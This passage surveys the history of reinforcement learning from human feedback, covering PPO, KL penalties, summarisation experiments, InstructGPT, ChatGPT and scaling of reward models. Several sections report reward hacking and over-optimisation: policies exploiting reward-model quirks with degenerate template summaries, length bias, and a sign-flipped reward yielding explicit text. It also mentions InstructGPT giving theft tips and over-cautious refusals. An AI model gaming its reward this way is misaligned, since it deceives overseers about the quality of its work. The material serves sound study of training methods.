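The penalty discourages the policy from always writing the same kind of summary and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, the model produced cheerful nonsense such as "easily easily easily!" In another case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty working, so the model learned to write fluent text that labellers would rate badly. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even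 when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

Stiennon and colleagues adjusted the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed for robotics and games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). The reward model scores only finished summaries, but PPO has to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. Another network, the value function, therefore estimates the expected final reward at each token. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome after it was than this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

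PPO makes several passes over each batch of samples, which saves effort but risks changing the policy too much on the evidence of a few samples. It therefore limits how far each probability can profitably move. For each token, training maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where A is the advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, there is nothing to gain from raising the probability above 0.12, and if its advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from lowering it below 0.08. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so large changes can still build up gradually. The clipping limits each step, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model.

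Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit, so training without a limit could leave a policy worse than random. Stiennon and colleagues had each policy write a million summaries in total and made four passes over each batch.

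### The best possible policy

The penalised reward has an exact best solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in full:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by e^(reward/β). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r in terms of π*, and putting this into the penalised reward shows that its average is

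β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so no policy can do better than π*.

Suppose the starting model writes one of three summaries, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy writes them with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Lowering the penalty weight to β = 0.5 gives the reward more influence, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

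The training therefore reweights outputs the starting model could already produce, and an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In principle this is a weak restriction, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. With β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so the best policy might often write a summary that the SFT model would almost never write.

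In practice the restriction is tighter, because the policy learns only from text it samples. A summary with a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled will probably not appear in a million attempts. In a simple test, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training samples, their policy's reward was still well below that estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap.

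Researchers can even reweight outputs without training a policy. Stiennon and colleagues had the SFT model write many summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest reward. At the same average reward, labellers found these summaries about as good as those from the PPO policies. The main drawback is that the model must write dozens or hundreds of summaries to keep one.

### Did the summaries get better?

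Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61% of the time, while a supervised-only model with ten times as many parameters won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback won about 70%. Feedback therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in size, and the gains from feedback and size appear to add up.

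Length could explain some of this. The feedback models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a labeller's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. The larger feedback model's win rate fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The correction assumes that extra length helps every model equally, which may not be quite right, but the feedback model also came out ahead when they directly compared summaries of similar length.

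Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- coherence, or how easy the summary is to read on its own;
- accuracy, or whether its statements match the post;
- coverage, or how much of the important information it includes;
- overall quality.

The feedback models did better on all four measures, and the largest improvement was in coverage. Summaries from the larger feedback model received a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model's summaries and 23% for those people had written of their own posts. Coherence was high for every model, including base models given only a few examples in the prompt. Pretraining had evidently made the summaries fluent, and human feedback mostly improved what they included.

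One post shows the difference. The writer has two jobs, forgot to give one boss the schedule from the other job, and so got no shifts that week. The supervised model's summary was readable but wrongly stated that the writer "had been scheduled for the wrong week". Labellers gave it 7 for coherence, 5 for accuracy and 3 for coverage. The summary from the feedback model of the same size got the facts right and scored 6, 7 and 6 on the same measures.

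The improvement also carried over to news articles, although the feedback models had trained only on Reddit posts, more than half of them about relationships. Labellers gave these average scores for overall quality:

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Overall quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, supervised training on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B base model with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
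| 6.7B, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, supervised training on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (11B), supervised training on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Supervised training on Reddit did not help with news, since the base model scored slightly higher without it. The model trained on human feedback came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Longer summaries tended to score higher, so it would probably have scored higher if it had written more.

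The first three sentences of the article ranked highest, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, and this time the researchers looked into why. In 20 of 143 comparisons, a labeller had rated the first three sentences at least three points above the reference summary. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, often because news sites write such highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. Ten of the references contained information that was not in the article. After correcting for length, the first three sentences still scored slightly higher than the references. Labellers may therefore prefer copied sentences because the human summary is poor, rather than because they are lazy.

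### How good the reward model was

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy at predicting labellers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points. At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons would add only about 3 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11. Larger-scale pretraining therefore improves the reward model as well as the model that writes the summaries. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as good as a single human at predicting another human's choice.

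The reward model also predicted labellers' preferences better than any other automatic measure available. Researchers had long graded summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human reference. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the same as chance, on pairs from the feedback model. The supervised model's own probabilities did no better than ROUGE on these pairs, and making that model larger did not reliably help. The reward model agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

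The reward model could detect small differences in meaning. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. But when a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, it scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. This is an early case of a bias towards length that later affected chat models. The reward model also often failed to penalize repetition, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

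### Too much optimisation

A policy can exploit weaknesses like these. To find out how far they could safely optimise, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model. They varied the penalty weight so that some policies stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it, then had labellers compare the policies' summaries with those the posters had written.

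Summaries improved at first as the policies moved away from the SFT model. After a point they got worse, even though the reward model's predicted scores kept rising. For the policies furthest from the SFT model, higher predicted scores went with lower human preference. This is called over-optimisation, and later work found formulas for how it progresses.

A policy with a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the main models, produced summaries that had lost their fluency but still contained the rough gist of each post. One poster had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued with a complaint about negative effects on "long term fitness progress". A post about a broken fridge and one about a roommate's rent produced nearly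 the same sentence with different nouns, and many of the summaries ended with "pls halp". The policy had apparently converged on a template that combined features the reward model scored highly, such as a problem, its consequences and a request for advice.

Like the reward model, ROUGE gives worse summaries if a program optimises it too hard. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, summary quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the reward model, and at a much lower level.

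### The missing comparison with demonstrations

The experiment did not test whether the labellers' thousands of hours would have been better spent writing good summaries for supervised training than judging summaries. Stiennon and colleagues considered that comparison too expensive. Their supervised models learned instead from whatever summaries Reddit users had written under their own posts, and imitating those perfectly would give a win rate of only about 50%. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore reflects a difference in data quality as well as in method. Reinforcement learning for the larger model also took substantial computation, equivalent to about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

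*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports a fairer test on passages from books. The same trained labellers wrote summaries and compared them, and the researchers measured how the quality of 6-billion-parameter models changed with the human time spent. At 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, reinforcement learning on comparisons was about as effective as imitating the written summaries. Beyond 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, additional time was much better spent on comparisons, which labellers could make three times as fast as they could write summaries. Comparisons were therefore worth paying for here, but mainly for a project that could already afford thousands of demonstrations.

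Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar pattern in more than a thousand training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, using more comparisons than demonstrations usually worked best. On summaries, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. They trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. For summaries, they used Reddit users' own text as the demonstrations and Stiennon and colleagues' data as the comparisons, so their result on summaries has the same weakness as the original experiment.

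Training a separate reward model helps, even though it can't contain any information about people's preferences that was not already in the comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that, on many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. A reward model can therefore learn to judge answers from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by this simple standard, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

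## InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022

Summarising Reddit posts is a single, well-defined task, but OpenAI's paying customers wanted GPT-3 to do many things, such as write advertisements and short stories, rewrite résumés and answer questions. GPT-3 often failed to do what they asked. In 2021, several groups of researchers tried to fix this by training models on existing research datasets reworded as instructions. OpenAI instead paid people to write and rank answers to the kinds of requests its customers made.

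### Instruction tuning with FLAN and T0

Researchers had already built hundreds of datasets of language tasks with known answers. In one common type, each item has two sentences and a label for whether the first implies the second. A template turns the item into a request, such as "If [first sentence] is true, is it also true that [second sentence]?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a broad mixture of such requests is called instruction tuning.

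In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets, using ten templates for each. They grouped the datasets into twelve types of task. To test the tuned model, FLAN, on one type, they used a version trained without any datasets of that type. Given only an instruction and no solved examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This comparison somewhat favors FLAN, because it used its best template for each dataset and the two base models had different pretraining. But FLAN also beat its own base model on most datasets.

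FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests that ask for the end of a sentence or paragraph. These tasks already resemble pretraining, so an instruction adds little. Instruction tuning improved models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on new types of task, but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity on the roughly 40 tasks they trained on.

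Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tuned T0, a model with only 11 billion parameters. Their 36 contributors wrote templates in deliberately varied styles. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task T0 had not trained on. More templates per dataset also made its scores less sensitive to the wording of a request. T0 and FLAN have different network designs and pretraining, so the size at which tuning starts to help may depend on the kind of model.

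Both projects measured ability on tasks with right answers. Neither tested whether people who typed their own requests would like the results.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed prompts written as plain instructions, which GPT-3's customers rarely wrote. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts, basing some on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on written answers to these prompts and released it in early 2021. Customers tried it in a web interface, with a notice that OpenAI might train on their prompts, and these prompts became the main source for later training. The researchers kept at most about 200 prompts per customer and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used for training.

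About 40 contractors wrote and ranked the answers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. More than 96% of the data was in English.

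Each stage of training used its own set of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The written answers were mostly short. For prompts that labellers had made up, half had 18 tokens or fewer. The researchers trained the SFT models for 16 passes over this data because people's ratings of the models kept rising, even though loss on unseen written answers stopped improving after the first pass.

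Ranking several answers at once produces comparisons quickly. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36. But the pairs overlap. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the outputs of policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model would have taken a lot of compute to use, and its training was less stable. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers.

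Reinforcement learning followed the procedure for summaries, with PPO and a KL penalty. Each policy wrote 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues added one term to what the policy maximises:

average of [r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z).

The first part is the penalised reward for answer y to prompt x, with β set to 0.02. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text and π(z) is the probability the policy gives it. This rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The weight γ was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote. "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained with both parts.

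The labellers were told to prioritise helpfulness when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The models were therefore judged partly on qualities that their training had given less weight.

### Which answers people preferred

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those from GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). GPT-3 did better with a well-written prompt that put examples of instructions and good answers before the user's request. To find the best prompt, two of the researchers spent an hour each trying different ones, then selected the one with the highest score from the reward model. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those from GPT-3 with this prompt in 71% of comparisons (±4 points).

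The result that drew the most attention was that the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a higher win rate than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the good prompt. Each model's win rate was measured against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

Most of the test prompts came from customers who had written them for an early InstructGPT model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. They also checked whether the models had merely learned the tastes of the 40 labellers, using a second group who had contributed no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not learned only the first group's tastes. But both groups were hired through the same two firms, so the result is limited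 evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

One prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continued the recipe with baking instructions. InstructGPT also began with a line about baking, but then wrote a proper list. It included 8 zucchini and a pound of ground beef, amounts the recipe did not give. A shopper would still find this answer far more useful than GPT-3's.

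InstructGPT could also follow instructions that were unlike most of its training data, though not always well. When asked in Swedish for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote one mostly in English but sometimes called the frog a "groda", the Swedish word. It had more trouble with requests that set several conditions at once, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also tended to accept false premises, and offered several explanations when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

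To compare human feedback with instruction tuning, Ouyang and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about 900,000 examples from each. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

Even the SFT model, trained on under 13,000 written answers, won about 70% of comparisons with the FLAN version and 73% with the T0 version. Since all three started from the same base model and none was trained with reinforcement learning, the advantage came from the data. Research datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, while most customers wanted open-ended writing. The comparison measured usefulness on customers' requests, so it does not contradict the finding that training on FLAN and T0 data made models better at research tasks.

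### Invented facts, truthfulness and toxicity

Some requests, such as summarising an article, call for an answer based only on the text supplied. Labellers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers to such requests and 21% of InstructGPT's. OpenAI's announcement, which also covered the SFT models, gave slightly different figures: 41% for GPT-3, 8% for SFT and 17% for InstructGPT. Training on written answers therefore reduced invention, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of that reduction, although people liked the resulting answers more. One reason may be that the SFT models had learned from very short answers, which leave less room for invention. These figures combine models of all three sizes.

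On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, an automatic grader marked 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 as both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT at the same size. The SFT model gave more true answers than GPT-3, but many of them were uninformative. The automatic grader probably inflates the improvement, as two of the test's creators pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues, who describe the gains found by human graders as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

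The effect on toxic language depended on the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue passages, many of them already offensive, and scored the results with an automatic tool on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Instruction given to the 175B model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

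InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at being polite or offensive on request. It was also better at answering dangerous requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 responded with more questions, while InstructGPT gave tips. The researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness first and had left refusals for later work.

InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3. The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". An unbiased model would give both versions the same probability and score 1. On the pairs about gender and occupation, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT scored 0.737.

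### The alignment tax and its partial repair

Ouyang and colleagues first trained policies without the pretraining term. Labellers liked the answers about as much as InstructGPT's, but the policies got worse at several standard tests, a loss called the alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few solved examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ because the first three tests measure how closely an answer's words match a reference and the last two measure accuracy.

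| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

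The tax did not affect every benchmark, as scores on RTE rose at every stage. The pretraining term recovered most of the losses but doubled the training time. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty weight 100 times the usual value did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. The KL penalty keeps the policy's answers to customers' prompts close to the SFT model's, but only the pretraining term trains the policy on other kinds of text.

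The repair looks less complete when the prompt contains no solved examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. On SQuADv2, GPT-3 scored 64.3 and InstructGPT scored 59.9. OpenAI announced that it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, which is fair for the average result but too generous for reading comprehension and translation.

### What each stage added, and what it cost

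Labellers saw a clear improvement from each step, first a good prompt, then SFT, and then reinforcement learning. It is harder to say how much each step contributed. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to the SFT model's 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, which converts win rates into differences in reward, puts these gaps at about 1.7 and 1.0. By that estimate, reinforcement learning would account for nearly 60% of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and SFT for the rest.

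This estimate is rough because no single scale of quality fits all the win rates. InstructGPT's 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a good prompt implies a gap of 0.9, which would make prompting slightly better than SFT. Yet the SFT model did better than GPT-3 with a good prompt when Ouyang and colleagues compared each against the same model.

SFT and InstructGPT also differed in their training data. Labellers wrote most of the prompts for SFT, while customers wrote most of the prompts for the later stages and for the tests. Some of InstructGPT's apparent advantage could therefore come from more relevant data rather than from reinforcement learning. Later experiments that held the data more nearly constant provide evidence on whether SFT alone would have been enough.

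The later stages used little computation.

| Training of the 175B model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pretraining term | 60 | 1.6% |

These figures leave out the labellers' wages and the failed experiments, though Ouyang and colleagues say the whole project cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. OpenAI argued that training with so little computation and data can teach a model few new abilities compared with pretraining, and is better thought of as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The small budget makes this plausible but does not prove it, since a short period of training could in principle teach something important.

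### Did feedback beat a hundredfold increase in size?

The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 is about 135 times as large as the smallest InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size had, and that further spending on feedback was a better investment than larger models. They limited this claim to the kinds of tasks their customers brought.

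The evidence is good for those tasks. GPT-3 often didn't attempt what customers asked for. People will usually prefer a short, plain response that does what they asked over a fluent one that doesn't, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model is large enough to write one. The small model also benefited from a larger one during training, when a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored its answers. Users didn't need to run the reward model, so the small model was still much cheaper to use than GPT-3.

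Tests with right answers give a very different picture. These scores are again for prompts with solved examples:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Winograd schemas (what a pronoun refers to) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
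| French-to-English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

On HellaSwag, feedback raised the small model's score by 1 point, while the large GPT-3 scored 24 points higher than the small one. Feedback helped the small model most on the pronoun test, where it answered 6 more of the 104 questions correctly. In every row, the small InstructGPT scored close to the small GPT-3 and far below the large one. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it had not acquired the larger model's skill at reading, translation or common-sense prediction.

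A user who wants a slogan might therefore be happy with the small model, while one who needs a French contract translated would do better with a large one. The large InstructGPT also gave true and informative answers 69% of the time in the automatic grading of TruthfulQA, compared with 29% for the small one. A developer who has already pretrained a large model does not have to choose between size and feedback, because training on feedback adds less than 2% to the computation.

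### ChatGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022. In a footnote to the announcement, it said the deployed models had been trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later disclosed that this method was supervised training on answers written by people and on the models' own answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. So for most of 2022, the InstructGPT models that customers used had not been trained with the reinforcement learning that Ouyang and colleagues describe.

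OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. For SFT, trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

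ChatGPT also had a new base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) reported that the series was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. AIwire also named text-davinci-003 as the model ChatGPT started from, but OpenAI's post does not confirm this. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's size, the amount of data used at any stage, or a win rate against InstructGPT or GPT-3.

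OpenAI published both models' answers to a prompt about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him. ChatGPT's answer is an improvement on the answer about eating socks, but a pair of examples chosen by OpenAI can't show how common the improvement was or which change in training caused it.

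OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still had faults and traced several of them to its training. ChatGPT was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, which OpenAI said was hard to fix for three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Written demonstrations could also teach it the wrong behavior, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned rather than on what the trainer knows. If a trainer states a fact the model hasn't learned, the model may learn to state facts without any basis. This problem should be smaller when the prompt contains all the necessary information, which is consistent with the low rate at which the SFT models made up information on such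 tasks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days of its release, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Many people first used a large language model through ChatGPT, and its training method is a plausible reason for its popularity.

ChatGPT's success is poor evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback improved language models, because so much else changed at once. Compared with GPT-3, ChatGPT also had a different base model, training on conversations, and a simple, free chat window that remembered earlier messages. Developers had had access to GPT-3.5 models with supervised training for months without nearly as much excitement, so a better base model was evidently not enough. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003, its first GPT-3.5 model for developers trained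 with reinforcement learning (PPO), in the same week as ChatGPT. The public's response to reinforcement learning therefore can't be separated from its response to the free chat window.

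## How model size changes what human feedback adds, 2022 to 2025

After ChatGPT's release, it was still unclear whether a larger base model would gain more from the same human feedback, or less because it had less left to learn from it. Several groups have trained models of very different sizes on similar feedback, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### Seven sizes of model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes seven models that Anthropic trained, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In other conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons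 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. Anthropic supervised the labelling less closely than OpenAI had in its work on summaries, and crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

The accuracy of the reward models rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of model size, and likewise with each doubling of the number of comparisons. Conflicting aims also reduced accuracy less in larger reward models. When the researchers gave the harm comparisons ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and by 1.5% for the largest.

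Bai and colleagues then trained policies of different sizes with PPO. Crowdworkers judged that even policies less than a fiftieth the size of the largest had improved. On a plot of preference against model size, the lines for models with and without RLHF run roughly parallel. As with summaries, feedback therefore added about as much to a large model as to a small one.

Results were different on tests with right answers. Small models' average accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, LAMBADA and TriviaQA, fell after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and did about as well as before when it also contained solved examples. Python programming followed the same pattern, although the feedback included hardly any code. The programming gain was modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the base model's prompt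 worked slightly better than RLHF.

Size may not fully explain why the large models avoided an alignment tax. Nearly all the comparisons were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little text like that of the small policies. Training the small policies was also often unstable. InstructGPT, moreover, had an alignment tax even at 175 billion parameters.

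### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Bai and colleagues also checked whether policies were exploiting quirks of their reward model. They split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, then the reward model used in training gave higher ones. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

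Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge so many policies would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as a stand-in. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model and scored its answers with the gold model. The small model's score is what a developer would see during training, and the gold score represents what people would think of the answers.

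The results fit simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d), when a program picks the best of n samples,

gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d), when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

The starting model's average reward is 0, and one unit of reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model cancel the gains. The square root of the KL divergence is a natural choice because, for small changes to a policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the divergence in proportion to its square. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

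Suppose that α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning. At a KL divergence of 16, d is 4 and the gold reward is 4 × (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.39), or about 0.65. The reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is e², or about 7.4. The table compares this case with one where β is 0.08.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward, β = 0.10 | Gold reward, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
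| 225 | 15.0 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

With the higher β, a developer who trained until the KL divergence reached 400 would lose almost all of the improvement. Lowering β by a fifth raises the best achievable reward by about 70% and lets the policy move much further before quality falls.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the initial rate of improvement (α) was nearly the same for every size of reward model. The coefficient for how much that improvement slowed and reversed as the policy moved further from its starting point (β) fell steadily as the reward model grew. Larger-scale pretraining can therefore make feedback more valuable.

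Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise of equal variance. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for luck, so true quality rises only half as much as the score. Quality usually falls only when the reward model gives inaccurate scores to answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving them higher scores after the extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this second kind of error.

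The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same for both. The larger policy was therefore no better at exploiting the reward model, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

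The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result.

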